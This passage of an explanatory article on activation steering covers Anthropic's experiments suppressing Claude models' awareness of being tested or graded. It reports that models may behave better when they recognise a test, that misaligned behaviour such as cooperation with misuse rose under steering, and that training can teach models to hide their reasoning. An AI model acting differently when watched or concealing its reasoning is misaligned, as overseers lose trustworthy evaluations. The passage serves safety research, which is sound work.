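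Nguyen and colleagues also compared four behavior-derived ways of building the vector, which raised mentions on MMLU by 24 to 28 points. Two of the methods optimize the vector to make chosen responses more likely. In the setting where the team compared directions, the optimized vectors were nearly perpendicular to the difference-in-means vectors. When such different directions have similar effects, a random vector of the same length would be a useful control.

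The team chose a separate layer for each setting, so some differences between datasets may be due to the choice of layer. A single AI judge scored every response, and nobody checked its scores against human ratings.

### Steering in Anthropic's alignment tests

Anthropic uses steering to check whether its safety tests are misleading. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, so researchers suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether it behaves worse.

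In 2025, Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 along sparse-autoencoder features that were related to evaluations and had become more active during post-training, according to *Tim Hua's Shortform*. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that this raised the measured rate of misalignment from 0% to 8%. Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 4.6 under steering for deception, sycophancy and knowledge of biology. *Avoiding Steering Awareness by Optimizing Steering* quotes the overall result, modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behavior, and points out that a model may notice the steering itself. The result alone doesn't show whether noticing the steering affected the model's behavior.

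The vectors for Claude Mythos Preview were behavior-derived. Anthropic built them from matched prompts that did or didn't describe a test, monitoring, or an agent that behaves differently when observed. Subtracting any of the three vectors made the model say less often that it was being tested and moderately increased misaligned behavior, mainly cooperation with misuse. Even then, it misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering. These experiments used an early version of the model.

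The evidence for Claude Mythos 5 is weaker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a test of three similar vectors on 200 scenarios, with five control vectors made from sentence pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Only one of the three, the vector for behaving differently when observed, clearly reduced mentions of being tested and increased misaligned behavior. But some of the control vectors increased misaligned behavior by a comparable amount, so the increase is hard to attribute to suppressing awareness of the test.

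The same system card covers grader awareness, a model's internal representation that something will grade its work. Researchers built vectors from single pairs of prompts, one describing the assistant as writing code and the other adding that it would be graded. Subtracting these vectors reduced certain presentation habits, such as flagging minor decisions as judgment calls, and lowered the model's training reward. The researchers had also tried and failed to measure grader awareness with sparse autoencoders. They used a somewhat different version of the model and found mainly superficial changes.

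None of these descriptions mentions using a causal test to choose the site or direction, so they are not evidence for circuit-derived interventions. The white-box section of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports no steering and relies on a tool that translates activations into text.

### Steering in a deployed model

No user sees the output of a steered test, so an off-target effect can mislead the researchers but doesn't harm users. A deployed intervention has to meet a much higher standard because it runs in every conversation where it applies.

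Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, briefly had a safeguard of this kind. For prompts about building highly capable AI, Anthropic could make the model less effective with methods including steering vectors, prompt changes and light fine-tuning. *Behold Mythos!* notes that users were not told when this happened. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic changed the policy within 48 hours of a strong negative reaction, and the model now visibly switches to Claude Opus 4.8.

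Anthropic also reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, though it doesn't attribute them to steering specifically. The safeguard was meant to make the model worse at a subject, so this case provides little evidence about whether steering can safely correct a disposition in a deployed model.

### Which route to start with

It usually makes sense to try a written instruction first, then training if the developer can change the weights. Instructions take little effort and did well in Yang and colleagues' comparison, and brief retraining corrected OpenAI's insecure-code model. However, the effects of instructions can fade over a long conversation. Training is particularly risky for dispositions such as honesty, because Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that training against a model's written reasoning can teach it to hide what it is doing. Steering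 may be better in that case, or when a developer needs a temporary change for a test.

If instructions and training aren't enough and the behavior is easy to elicit, the developer should start with a difference-in-means vector. Finding one takes a few hundred examples and one pass over the layers. The developer should look for causal components only if the vector fails to meet a limit, as in the worked example.

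Rare or hidden behavior is harder, because there may be no examples to average. If the developer can describe the behavior, contrasting descriptions may be enough to build a vector, as they were for grader awareness. If nobody knows what to describe, it is better to start by searching for causes. The developer could compare features before and after a change in training, as OpenAI did, or examine the features behind a suspicious decision, as Marks and colleagues did. They could then steer with each candidate feature to see whether it produces the behavior.

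To change several behaviors at once, a developer should build a separate direction for each and choose where to apply them using causal tests that cover all the behaviors. The evidence for this advice is fairly thin, because it comes mostly from DuoSteer, which Yan and Yao never compared with adding both directions at a single layer. A developer should also test that simpler version, and keep the more complicated one only if it performs better on the same tests.
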